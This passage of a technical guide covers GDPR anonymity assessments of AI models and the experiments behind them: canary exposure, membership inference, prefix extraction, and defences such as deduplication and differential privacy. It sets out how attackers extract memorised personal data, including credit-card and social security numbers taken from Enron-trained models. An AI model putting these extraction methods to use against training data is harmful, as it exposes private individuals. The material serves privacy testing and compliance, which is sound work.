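The EDPB suggests structured tests against membership inference, attribute inference, data exfiltration, regurgitation, model inversion and reconstruction attacks. Attribute inference reveals an unknown detail about someone, such as a diagnosis. Regurgitation occurs when a generative model outputs training data. Model inversion uses a model's behaviour to infer the data behind it, such as the face that belongs to a name. Reconstruction attacks try to rebuild whole training records. A model that withstands well-known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks.

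The documentation should include the threat model, the measures taken for each data source, the ratio of training data to parameters, and figures for the likelihood of re-identification. Test reports should say who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. Velli (2024) explains that the controller, the organisation responsible for using the data, must provide evidence that the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant. If an authority can't confirm from the evidence that the measures worked, it may find that the controller has broken its duty of accountability, even if nobody has shown that the model leaks.

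### The French method

The French authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure, first published on 22 July 2025, according to Bouguettaya in *France*. The English version, CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), begins with warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data. These include names or photographs in the training data, rare records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, overfitting and training without differential privacy. Unlike the German authorities and the EDPB's list, CNIL names duplicates as a warning sign and recommends removing exact and approximate ones.

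One of CNIL's examples is a network that learns to recognise household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training data have a certain appliance, the network may be much more confident about those homes than about homes outside the training data with the same appliance. An attacker could use this difference to find out which homes supplied data. CNIL considers the rare records and the network's large number of parameters enough reason to call for attack tests.

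Developers can check most of the warning signs before training, but they can't measure overfitting until they have a model. They can therefore usually predict whether they will need attack tests and set aside comparison data in time. A model without warning signs isn't necessarily anonymous, and CNIL expects attack tests in most cases.

CNIL recommends starting tests with the easiest attacks. In one example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and trains it further on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple queries to the model then extract personal data that came from the public text. The hospital may stop testing, but must assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract. If it continues with harder attacks, it may be able to show that the reports are better protected. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, but could match its safeguards to the actual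 risk.

The French method also distinguishes the model from the complete system, as the prompt-injection tests did. A model that isn't anonymous can be part of a system whose use falls outside the GDPR if users can't access the model and measures such as restricted access and altered outputs make extraction sufficiently unlikely. To support such a claim, the provider must always test the complete system with attacks. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR, so the French position is compatible with the German view that a filter doesn't erase anything.

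A model's status can change as attacks improve, and CNIL advises providers to repeat the analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach to CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

### Anonymous for whom?

The 2024 opinion relied partly on criteria for anonymous data that European authorities had published ten years earlier. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July, update those criteria. The guidelines are still a draft, and the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

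The main legal change is in whose ability to re-identify people determines whether data are personal. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) contrasts two approaches. Under the absolute approach, data are personal if any third party could re-identify someone. The relative approach, which the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in EDPS v SRB, considers whether the party in question could realistically do so. Under the relative approach, a model might be anonymous for a company that buys it but not for the hospital that trained it and still has the patients' files.

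Developers who publish their models gain little from this. The EDPB says the relevant parties can include investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. If an organisation is likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data count as personal for the sender too. The EDPB also warns against arguing that nobody would have a motive to identify anyone. That argument helped the developer of the apple sorter, but it is much weaker where personal data are involved.

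For models, the most important of the draft's three criteria is that nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person. If a bank learns from old loans that customers with certain characteristics often fail to repay, it can infer something about a new applicant. This inference doesn't violate the criterion because the applicant was never in the data. To find out whether an inference depends on someone's record, one can compare the results produced with and without that record. If the inference works equally well with both results, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison.

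### Putting a number on "insignificant"

None of these authorities says how small a likelihood must be to count as "insignificant". CNIL recommends "acceptable levels" of differential privacy but gives no value for epsilon. A developer could reasonably object that they can't test a model against these standards without a numerical threshold. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, also concludes that the draft guidelines won't allow definitive assessments.

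The objection is correct about the law, since a developer can't know in advance which test result an authority will accept. A universal figure would be hard to choose because the risk depends on who can use the model and how they can attack it. But developers can set and justify their own figure for a particular model, as the bank did for its identity-card check.

Suppose the hospital in CNIL's example trained its model on reports about 20,000 patients. An average success rate would be a poor criterion, because the likelihood of a successful attack has to be insignificant for each patient. Even an attack with a 0.1 per cent chance of working on any one patient would expose 20 patients on average. The EDPB says an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

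The hospital knows exactly who is in the training data and can run an attack on all 20,000 patients, whereas someone testing an agent can never try every possible web page. Testing a random sample of 1,000 patients would be much less reliable. If 58 patients were vulnerable, the sample would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time.

The criterion also has to account for how far an attacker can trust the result. Suppose a membership-inference attack flags 250 of the patients, but also 200 of 20,000 similar people whose reports the hospital kept out of training. Only 250 of the 450 people flagged, or 56 per cent, were in the training data, so the attacker learns little. An attack that flags just 20 patients and nobody from the comparison group is far more dangerous, because the attacker can rely on its results. The EDPB gives a similar example, in which someone infers the salaries of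 a company's staff but can be confident only that one of them is right. Since that person can't tell which one, the inference doesn't count as a violation.

To test for extraction, the hospital could give testers full access to the model and the first half of each patient's report, and have them make 1,000 attempts per patient to obtain the diagnosis. The model would fail if any patient's diagnosis appeared significantly more often than in the output of a comparison model trained without that patient's data. Training a separate comparison model for each of the 20,000 patients would be far too expensive, but ten models that each leave out a different tenth of the patients would cover everyone.

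The hospital also needs to define "significantly" with a number. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 200 of the 20,000 patients would fail the test by chance. A rate of one in a million reduces the chance of even one false alarm to about 2 per cent, if the calculation also allows for random differences between training runs. With such a strict rate, the test may miss small leaks, so the hospital should decide beforehand how large a leak it must detect.

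The EDPB recommends safety margins because attackers' abilities may grow. The hospital can add one to the test by allowing 1,000 attempts where it expects 100, or by giving testers full access to a model that staff will only query. An authority could still reject the hospital's criterion. But CNIL says a provider may avoid liability for a later leak if its analysis was sufficient and well documented, the leak resulted from an unforeseeable advance in attacks, and the provider responded properly.

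If the model fails the anonymity test, the hospital can still use it by treating it as personal data and complying with the GDPR. This may be easier than proving that the model is anonymous, since the hospital already handles patients' files under those rules.

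## Regularisation and the planted-secret experiments

The German guide and the EDPB's opinion both list regularisation among the measures that protect training data. Experiments suggest that it helps against some leaks but hardly at all against others. In many of these experiments, researchers plant an invented secret, called a canary, in the training data and measure how strongly the model memorises it.

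Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in five megabytes of financial news. They trained a small language model with about 600,000 parameters on the text and checked whether it had memorised the number. Since a model can also predict text it has not memorised, they compared the probability the model gave this number with the probability it gave every other nine-digit number they could have planted.

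### Exposure measured in bits

Testers sort all the possible secrets by the probability that the model gives them, with the most probable first. The canary's place in this list is its rank, and its exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. A canary in first place has an exposure of 29.9 bits, since log₂(1) is zero. In thousandth place, its exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker has to try. If the model has not memorised the canary, every rank is equally likely, and the exposure is below 1 bit about half the time.

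In this experiment, the model ranked the canary first, giving it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117, which differs from the canary by one digit.

A canary that ranks first may still never appear in the model's ordinary output. After "The random number is", the model's most probable next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities can search for the whole number. Carlini and colleagues designed a search method that needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. They also tried it on real secrets in e-mails that a regulator had published from the US energy company Enron. They trained a separate model on each employee's e-mails and extracted three of the ten credit-card and social security numbers they tested.

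### Early stopping, dropout and weight decay

With early stopping, the developer ends training when the loss on a separate validation set stops falling. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters:

total loss = average training loss + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

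A larger λ makes it more expensive to fit details that lower the average loss only slightly.

Regularisation can weaken membership inference by narrowing the gap between training and test performance. In a simple attack on a classifier, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the classifier labels it correctly. Suppose the classifier correctly labels all its training records and 70 per cent of new ones. If the attacker tests equal numbers of both, they guess correctly for all the training records and 30 per cent of the new ones, or 65 per cent overall. If regularisation changes the classifier's accuracy to 85 per cent on training records and 75 per cent on new ones, the attacker is right only 55 per cent of the time, little better than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

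A rare secret hardly affects these averages. But training still pushes the model strongly towards memorising it, because a model that hasn't memorised a random nine-digit number has a loss of about 30 bits on it, however well it knows English. Weight decay adds a slight penalty for storing the number, but the possible reduction in loss is large. Early stopping depends on the validation loss, which doesn't change when the model memorises a number that isn't in the validation set.

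### The results from 2018

The model began to memorise the canary almost immediately. When Carlini and colleagues trained the model on a tenth of the news text, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 bits after three. In another run, on a twentieth of the text, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when test loss was also lowest. Early stopping would therefore have kept the version of the model that had memorised the canary most strongly.

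They tested weight decay on the same small sample because the model didn't overfit on the full text. Weight decay reduced the overfitting but had no effect on exposure. They also tested dropout rates from 0 to 90 per cent, training ten models at each rate. They found no statistically significant reduction in memorisation, and rates above 30 per cent made the model less accurate.

Differential privacy worked much better. Without it, the estimated exposure was 31.0 bits (the estimate can exceed the true maximum) and the test loss was 1.17. With an epsilon of 0.65, exposure fell to 1.1 bits and the loss rose to 1.69. Even with an epsilon of a billion, which provides practically no privacy guarantee, exposure was only 2.8 bits and the loss was 1.26. A little noise and a limit on each example's influence hid this canary, but this doesn't prove they would defeat a different attack. Private training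 also took 10 to 100 times as long.

Batch size also had a large effect on exposure. This ordinary training setting is the number of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. For one network, exposure was 9.0 bits with batches of 16 and 32.5 bits with batches of 128, although the test loss was nearly the same. A developer could therefore use canaries to compare several settings and choose one that reduces memorisation, but small batches can make training very slow.

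These experiments are now old, and most of the models were tiny. Such models are trained on a small text many times over, which makes a single canary easy to memorise. By contrast, in the paper's largest test, Carlini and colleagues planted canaries among the billions of word sequences used to train Smart Compose, Google's program for completing sentences in e-mails. Canaries that appeared only once or a few times had negligible exposure, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached only 10 bits.

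### What changed with newer models

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, which means they trained existing models further on smaller datasets containing private details. Their results are more favourable to early stopping. Memorisation kept rising after validation loss reached its minimum, until the models had made roughly ten times as many passes through the data, so stopping when validation loss was lowest prevented much of it.

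The benefit of early stopping depends on what else the model is learning. In one dataset, the model had to learn only the contact details of invented job applicants. Memorisation stayed flat until the validation loss reached its lowest point, so early stopping ended training before memorisation rose. In another dataset, of student essays containing names, addresses and telephone numbers, memorisation rose from the start, much as it had in 2018, because the validation loss depended mostly on the ordinary text of the essays.

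A further experiment shows how this can harm a minority. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues hid 20 records with random four-digit numbers among 2,000 training examples. The model memorised the numbers more strongly than when it trained on the 20 records alone. Training on the other examples kept lowering the validation loss for several more passes, and the model trained on the 20 numbers again in each one.

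Other choices made before training starts also reduced memorisation. Larger datasets and lower learning rates (smaller adjustments at each step) helped, even when the models fitted their training data equally well. Among the methods that restrict the model itself, LoRA worked best. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. On the 20 hidden numbers, LoRA leaked less as the developers reduced the number of added parameters. Dropout and weight decay barely reduced memorisation unless they also seriously damaged the model's performance, so the 2018 conclusion about those two techniques still holds.

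### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A language model normally learns to predict every token in its training text. The goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves some tokens out of this exercise. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a number k. With k = 4, about one token in four will not count.
2. For each token, a fixed rule turns the few tokens before it into a number, which determines whether the token counts.
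3. The model predicts all the tokens as usual, but the training program calculates the loss only from those that count.
4. The model can still read the omitted tokens when it predicts the ones that follow.

If G is the set of tokens that count and |G| is their number, the loss is

L = −(1/|G|) × Σ_(i in G) log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The fixed rule leaves out the same tokens from every copy of a repeated passage, except perhaps the first few, whose preceding tokens may differ. If the program chose tokens at random each time, the model would soon have been trained on all of them. To reproduce the passage later, the model has to predict the missing tokens, and one wrong prediction can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. With k = 4, the chance that a 50-token passage loses no tokens is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million.

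Short secrets get less protection. If every digit of a nine-digit number is a token, the chance that the program leaves none of them out is 0.75⁹, or about 7.5 per cent. But if it leaves out two digits and the model memorises the other seven, an attacker has only 100 candidates to try, and the exposure is still at least 29.9 − 6.6 = 23.3 bits.

Membership inference also remains possible, because the model trains normally on most of each record. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the goldfish loss on the essays with their smallest model. Even when the loss left out a third of the tokens, an attacker shown one private detail from the training data and one from other essays would have correctly told them apart 76 per cent of the time. The goldfish loss makes more sense for a developer who mainly wants to prevent long word-for-word copies.

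### Replacing repeated e-mail addresses

Another approach, randomised masked fine-tuning, changes the text itself. The developer keeps the first appearance of each e-mail address and replaces all later appearances with invented addresses. Joshi and Smith (2025) tried this in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* on 10,000 Enron e-mails. These contained 24,480 different addresses, one of which appeared 879 times.

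An invented address keeps one part of the original (the first name, the surname or the domain), and a program draws the other parts at random from lists. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org. The text still looks like an e-mail, but the model sees the real address only once in each pass through the data.

Joshi and Smith fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the original e-mails and on the masked ones. For comparison, they also trained it on a version deduplicated by removing headers with repeated addresses. At 30 points during training, they gave each model the same 16,000 passages from the web and counted the Enron addresses in its output. The table shows the averages. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower values are better.

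| Training data | Addresses leaked | Perplexity on unseen Enron e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| Original e-mails | 0.308% | 6.432 |
| Repeated addresses replaced | 0.049% | 6.798 |
| Headers with repeated addresses removed | 0.084% | 7.963 |

If the percentages refer to the 24,480 addresses in the training data, masking reduced the average leak from about 75 addresses to 12. Joshi and Smith report a reduction of 80.81 per cent, but the averages in the table work out to 84 per cent. They may have calculated the reduction at each of the 30 points before averaging. Perplexity rose modestly, by 5.7 per cent. A second model, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

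The comparison with deduplication is less convincing, because removing headers naturally makes a model worse at predicting e-mails that have them. On Wikipedia text and web pages, the model trained without those headers had lower perplexity than the one trained on masked e-mails.

The method also does nothing for a person whose address appears only once, and most of the addresses appear once or twice. The web passages were ordinary text, not attempts to extract anything, so an attacker who knows how a particular e-mail begins might extract more. Some of the invented addresses could belong to real people, who might then receive messages meant for someone else, but a developer can avoid this by using domains that nobody can register.

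### Redacting the question but not the answer

Removing a secret from only part of a record can be worse than leaving it in. Fine-tuning often uses pairs of an input and a target, such as a customer's message and the reply the model should learn to write. The model reads the input, but only the target counts towards the loss.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a study from OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries with secret codes in such pairs. The code always appeared in the target. In some runs it also appeared in the input, while in others the researchers replaced it there with "[redacted]". After training, they hid the code from the input in every case and tested whether the model had memorised it.

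One experiment used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, trained to classify banking enquiries. The canaries had four-digit codes, so the highest possible exposure was log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. The median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances when the input contained the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when the input was redacted.

A model can predict a code that is in its input by copying it, so memorising the code does little to reduce the loss. When the code is missing from the input, memorising it is the only way to reduce the loss, which is also why rare secrets are hard to regularise away. When the researchers put a different code in the input, the model trained on visible codes reproduced the new one every time, confirming that it was copying. Disguising the code in the input, for instance by replacing digits with the names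 of fruit, generally led to more memorisation than leaving it visible and less than redacting it.

A company that removes account numbers from customers' messages but leaves them in its own replies could therefore increase the risk it wants to reduce. It should remove them from both. Leaving them in both is not safe either, because the tests used invented codes and a limited set of attacks, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure as a general guarantee.

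### A penalty for knowing too much

The goldfish loss leaves out tokens without regard to whether they are private. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a penalty, also called TRAP, that is meant to act only on what a model has learned from individual records. The developer splits the data into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. The target model, which the developer intends to release, trains on the other half. If the target gives a token a much higher probability than the reference does, it has probably memorised that token. For each token, the training loss is

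−log p + w × max(0, log p − log q − c)

Here p is the probability that the target gives to the correct token, and q is the probability that the reference gives it. The number c is the lead the developer tolerates, and w is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the next token is a digit in someone's telephone number. The reference model gives it a probability of 10 per cent and the target model 80 per cent, so the target's lead is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. With c = 0 and w = 2, the penalty pushes the target's probability down twice as hard as the ordinary loss pushes it up, so the probability starts to fall. For a common word to which both models give 80 per cent, the penalty is zero and training continues as usual, so nobody has to mark the private details in advance.

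The table gives results for the 70-million-parameter model on the student essays. As before, the attacker has to tell a private detail that was in the training data from one that was not, and uses the most successful of four scores. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training method | Loss on new essays | Attacker is right |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish loss, one token in 32 left out | 3.50 | 83.5% |
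| Goldfish loss, one token in three left out | 3.59 | 76.0% |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 8 | 3.73 | 58.5% |
| LoRA | 3.36 | 60.5% |
| TRAP, w = 2, c = 0.2 | 3.52 | 58.0% |
| TRAP with LoRA, w = 1, c = 0 | 3.37 | 58.5% |
| LoRA, trained on both halves | 3.30 | 57.5% |

In this test, TRAP protected about as well as differential privacy and produced a better model, but it offers no formal guarantee. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say TRAP beats the alternatives even when those train on all the data, but plain LoRA trained on both halves (the last row) did at least as well here. One of the four scores can't measure leaks properly when the target has also seen the reference model's data, so the true leak in that case may be larger. The test also used only 48 details from outside the training data, too few for a difference of one or two points to be meaningful.

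The evidence for TRAP is stronger on the 20 hidden numbers. With a 160-million-parameter model, the attacker could identify them almost perfectly after ordinary training and about 75 per cent of the time with the largest version of LoRA. Adding the penalty to LoRA hardly affected the loss and lowered the figure to 57 per cent, which is within the range of chance for only 20 secrets.

A developer has to plan for TRAP before training, because the two halves of the data must not share any secrets. If a patient's telephone number is in both, the reference model memorises it too, and the penalty doesn't flag it as private. They should therefore deduplicate the data before splitting it. The developer must also keep the reference model secret, since it has no protection of its own. Adaptive attacks have defeated many defences for image classifiers, but nobody has yet tested TRAP against one.

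### Canaries in an acceptance criterion

A canary test is easy to write into an acceptance criterion because the developer knows the secrets and can fix the pass mark before training. Suppose a hospital plants 100 different nine-digit numbers, once each. A number that the model hasn't memorised has a probability of 2⁻ˣ of reaching an exposure of x bits or more. With a limit of 10 bits, the chance that at least one number exceeds it by luck is 9 per cent. With a limit of 14 bits, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Four-digit codes would be useless with the 14-bit limit because their exposure can't exceed 13.3 bits.

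At the 14-bit limit, an attacker who tries the most probable numbers first still needs about 61,000 guesses to find the right one. That may be acceptable if the number is useful only in a system that locks after a few wrong attempts. Testers can measure exposures of up to about 20 bits by scoring a random sample of a million numbers instead of all one billion.

The hospital must also decide where in training the canaries go. With a constant learning rate, median exposure rose from 3.7 bits to the maximum when Schwarzschild and colleagues moved eight appearances of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last. When the learning rate fell during training, the same move lowered exposure from 8.8 to 1.3 bits. Exposure also depended on how often other canaries appeared. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when all the others also appeared four times,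 but reached the maximum when others appeared more often. A developer who could choose these details after a trial run could make almost any model pass.

A model can also pass a canary test and fail another privacy test. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, planted canaries in DNA sequences and fine-tuned four models on them. They tried to extract the canaries, looked for unusually low prediction errors on training sequences, and ran membership inference attacks. All four models had memorised some of their data, including one with 7 billion parameters trained only through LoRA. The test that revealed this varied by model, so the researchers judge each model by its worst result.

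The experiments used artificial sequences and reference genomes, not patient data, and the results may differ for patients' genomes because relatives share much of their DNA. The hospital should set one limit for the canaries and another for membership inference on its actual patients, and reject the model if it exceeds either.

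## Deduplicating the C4 web corpus

Researchers choose how often the secret appears in a canary experiment, but they don't control repetition in text collected from the web, where the same advertisement or news report can appear thousands of times. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four datasets for repeated text. The largest was C4, a collection of about 360 million English web documents assembled to train a model called T5. One 61-word sentence, a garbled advertisement for wedding decorations, appeared 61,036 times in C4.

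C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but the sentence presumably survived because the text around it varied. The creators of RealNews, another of the four datasets, had compared only the first 100 characters of each news article, so copies with different openings remained. Lee and colleagues wrote two programs to find duplicates that such simple rules miss.

### Exact matches with a suffix array

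The first program removes passages of at least 50 tokens that occur word for word in more than one document. Comparing every document in C4 with every other would take about 67 quadrillion comparisons. The program avoids this with a suffix array, an alphabetical index of every position in the text. Lee and colleagues illustrate it with the word "banana":

1. The program joins all the documents into one long sequence.
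2. It considers every suffix, meaning the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" are banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a.
3. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions. The order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana, so the array is 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3.
4. It compares each suffix with the next one in the list. Here "ana" and "anana" are neighbours and share three letters, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2.
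5. If two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, the program removes the shared passage from one of the documents.

Sorting puts repeated passages next to each other, so one pass through the sorted array finds them all. For C4, the program built the array in less than 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, then removed the repeats in less than an hour.

Matches of under 10 tokens are mostly ordinary phrases. Lee and colleagues inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no accidental ones, and doubled the minimum length to 50 to be safe. This margin protects ordinary text from deletion but does little for privacy, because a 30-token line with someone's name, address and telephone number could recur any number of times as long as the text around it differed.

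### Near-duplicates with MinHash

Many web pages come from a template in which only a name, a place or a date changes. A change every 40 tokens or so is enough to defeat the first program. The second program therefore compares whole documents by a method called MinHash:

1. It splits each document into overlapping runs of five words. A document of 104 words has 100 runs.
2. It measures similarity by the Jaccard index, the number of runs that two documents share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
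3. To estimate the index cheaply, it uses a hash function, which turns each run into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest number for each document. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals their Jaccard index, because any of their runs is equally likely to produce it and the documents agree only if they share that run.
4. It repeats this with 9,000 hash functions and divides the results into 450 groups of 20.
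5. Two documents become candidates if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group.
6. For candidates only, it calculates the actual Jaccard index and the edit similarity, which is 1 minus the share of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. If both exceed 0.8, the documents count as duplicates.

If s is the Jaccard index, all 20 numbers in a group agree with probability s²⁰. The chance that two documents become candidates is therefore

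P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

For two documents with a similarity of 0.8, s²⁰ is 0.0115 and P is 99.5 per cent. For a similarity of 0.5, s²⁰ is about one in a million and P is 0.043 per cent, or one pair in 2,300. At 0.7, about 30 per cent of pairs become candidates, and the final check rejects them. The program thus finds nearly all the near-duplicates and spends little time checking other pairs.

A threshold of 0.8 is stricter than it sounds, because changing one word can alter five runs. If a copy of a 104-word document has two changed words far apart, it shares 90 of 110 distinct runs with the original, a similarity of 0.82. A third such change lowers this to 85 of 115, or 0.74, and the copy no longer counts as a duplicate.

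A developer who keeps one document per cluster may also delete more than the threshold suggests. The program links matching documents into clusters, so if A matches B and B matches C, all three end up together even if A and C are rather different. Two flight advertisements that Lee and colleagues print as near-duplicates share less than a third of their five-word runs, presumably because a chain of similar advertisements connects them. The largest cluster in C4 had 250,933 documents.

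### Three models trained on C4

Removing exact repeats reduced C4 by 6.7 per cent, from 177.3 to 165.4 billion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced it by only 2 per cent. In RealNews, exact repeats made up almost a fifth of the text.

Lee and colleagues then trained three language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, and additional texts from 32-token prompts. A token counted as copied if it was part of a passage of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. The table shows the share of copied tokens after one pass through the data.

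| Prompt | Original C4 | Near-duplicates removed | Exact repeats removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.93% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| Start of a training document that had duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Start of a training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Start of a new document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

Without a prompt, the models trained on deduplicated data copied at least ten times less than the original model. This advantage shrank with more training. After a second pass, the model trained without near-duplicates copied about six times less than the original, and the model trained without exact repeats copied about nine times less.

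The third row matters most for privacy, since a personal letter or a medical report usually has no duplicates. Removing near-duplicates made no difference in that row. Lee and colleagues also did not separate harmful from harmless copying, and much of the text the models reproduced was advertising.

Deduplication hardly affected accuracy. All three models predicted new C4 text about equally well, except for validation documents with duplicates in the training set, which the model trained on the original data could have memorized. On Wikipedia text, removing exact repeats lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, more than the variation of about 1 point between training runs of a smaller model. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one large model for each version of the data.

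*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models with 146 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, had a higher test loss when those tokens came from a further deduplicated version of C4. The test text came from the regular C4, repeats included, so part of the difference may reflect weaker recall of repeated text rather than poorer language modelling. Testing on documents with no copies in the training data would show how much deduplication affects language modelling itself. In C4, 4.6 per cent of the validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training data.

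The method can also delete useful text. Lee and colleagues point out that author credits often recur across many documents, so the program may remove a credit and leave the text it belongs to. Models that answer questions from memory may also need a fact to appear more than once in the training data.

### Ten copies, a thousand times the output

Deleting less than 7 per cent of the text removed more than 90 per cent of the unprompted copying, probably because models reproduce repeated passages disproportionately often. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often 100-character training passages appeared in the output of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On average, a model generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

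A model produces a passage with ten copies in its training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy, so over this range output grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. By this rule, removing half the copies of a passage reduces its output to an eighth, and leaving two copies instead of one makes the model produce it eight times as often. Ten copies of one passage lead to about 100 times as much copied output as single copies of ten different passages. The rule is an average over many passages and may not hold for any particular one, but it is good enough to show that the most duplicated passages are the ones to check first.

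Kandpal and colleagues then generated a million texts with each of two models from the C4 experiment. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained without exact repeats reproduced 68,090, about 95 per cent fewer.

An attacker who doesn't have the training data must next work out which generated passages were copied from it. Kandpal and colleagues tried three membership-inference scores for this. Suppose the attacker has to pick the copied passage from a pair generated by the model, one copied and one new. Deduplication reduced the share of correct choices from 86 to 68 per cent for one score and from 76 to 67 per cent for another. For the third score, which compares the model with a separate reference model, the share fell only from 88 to 87 per cent. The few passages that a deduplicated model still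 reproduces may be unusual ones that are easy to recognise.

For passages that occurred only once, all three scores did little better than guessing on average. But when Kandpal and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of new passages, the reference score caught 10 per cent of the copied passages that had occurred once, compared with the 0.1 per cent that guessing would have caught. The term "near-chance" in their abstract understates how well the reference score did.

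Training for more than one pass also repeats the data. When the number of passes doubled, the model generated text from its training data about three times as often, whether or not that text had duplicates. At that rate, a model trained for four passes instead of one would generate such text about nine times as often, and cleaning the data file cannot prevent this.

### Prompting with the start of a passage

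An attacker may already know how a document begins, and a tester who has the training data certainly does. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, base their extraction test on this. A passage s is extractable with k tokens of context if

- the training data contain a prefix p of k tokens directly followed by s, and
- the model outputs exactly s when it receives p and always picks the most probable next token.

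For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester enters the first four words and checks whether the model supplies the number. In the experiments, the text the model had to supply, s, was always 50 tokens long. Carlini and colleagues tested about 500,000 passages on the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. They deliberately included many heavily duplicated passages.

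They found three log-linear relations, which means that the share of extractable passages follows

share = a + b × log₁₀(x)

where x is the size of the model, the number of copies or the length of the prompt, and a and b are constants that differ for each. Multiplying x by ten always adds the same number of percentage points.

A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages completed, so a doubling adds almost 6. Better guessing doesn't explain this, because the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40 per cent of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other data, completed about 6 per cent.

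The share of passages completed rose steadily as the number of copies increased from 2 to 900. Given 150-token prompts, the model with 2.7 billion parameters completed 53.6 per cent of the passages that had 100 copies. It also completed some passages that had only a few copies, though rarely.

The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65 per cent when prompted with 450. A tester who uses only short prompts will therefore miss much of what the model has memorised. Limiting the length of users' prompts makes extraction harder in an online service, but is useless once the developer has published the model.

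These percentages apply to a sample full of repeats. In a random sample of the Pile, the largest model completed 7 per cent of 1,000-token passages, and the largest GPT-2 model completed 2 per cent.

A log-linear relation, which grows ever more slowly, can be consistent with the cubic growth that Kandpal and colleagues found, because the two teams measured different things. To generate a 50-token passage by random sampling, a model has to pick the right token 50 times in a row. If more copies raise the probability of each token from 80 to 90 per cent, the probability of the whole passage rises about 360-fold (0.9⁵⁰ ÷ 0.8⁵⁰). In the prefix test, each correct token only has to be the most probable one, which it already is at 80 per cent.

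Carlini and colleagues also ran the test on the three C4 models. Removing exact repeats lowered the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, but deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspect the programs missed variants of these passages.

### Altered copies

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, measured how much such variants matter. They were designing copyright traps, made-up sequences that authors can hide in their web pages to check later whether a developer trained a model on those pages. Deduplication would remove ten identical copies of a trap, so they tried ten slightly different versions.

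Researchers planted ten versions of a 100-token sequence in each of 100 books, using a different sequence for each book, and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then tested whether membership inference could tell the planted sequences from similar ones the model had never seen.

| Versions in the training data | Attacker is right |
|---|---|
| One copy | 59% |
| Ten identical copies | 90% |
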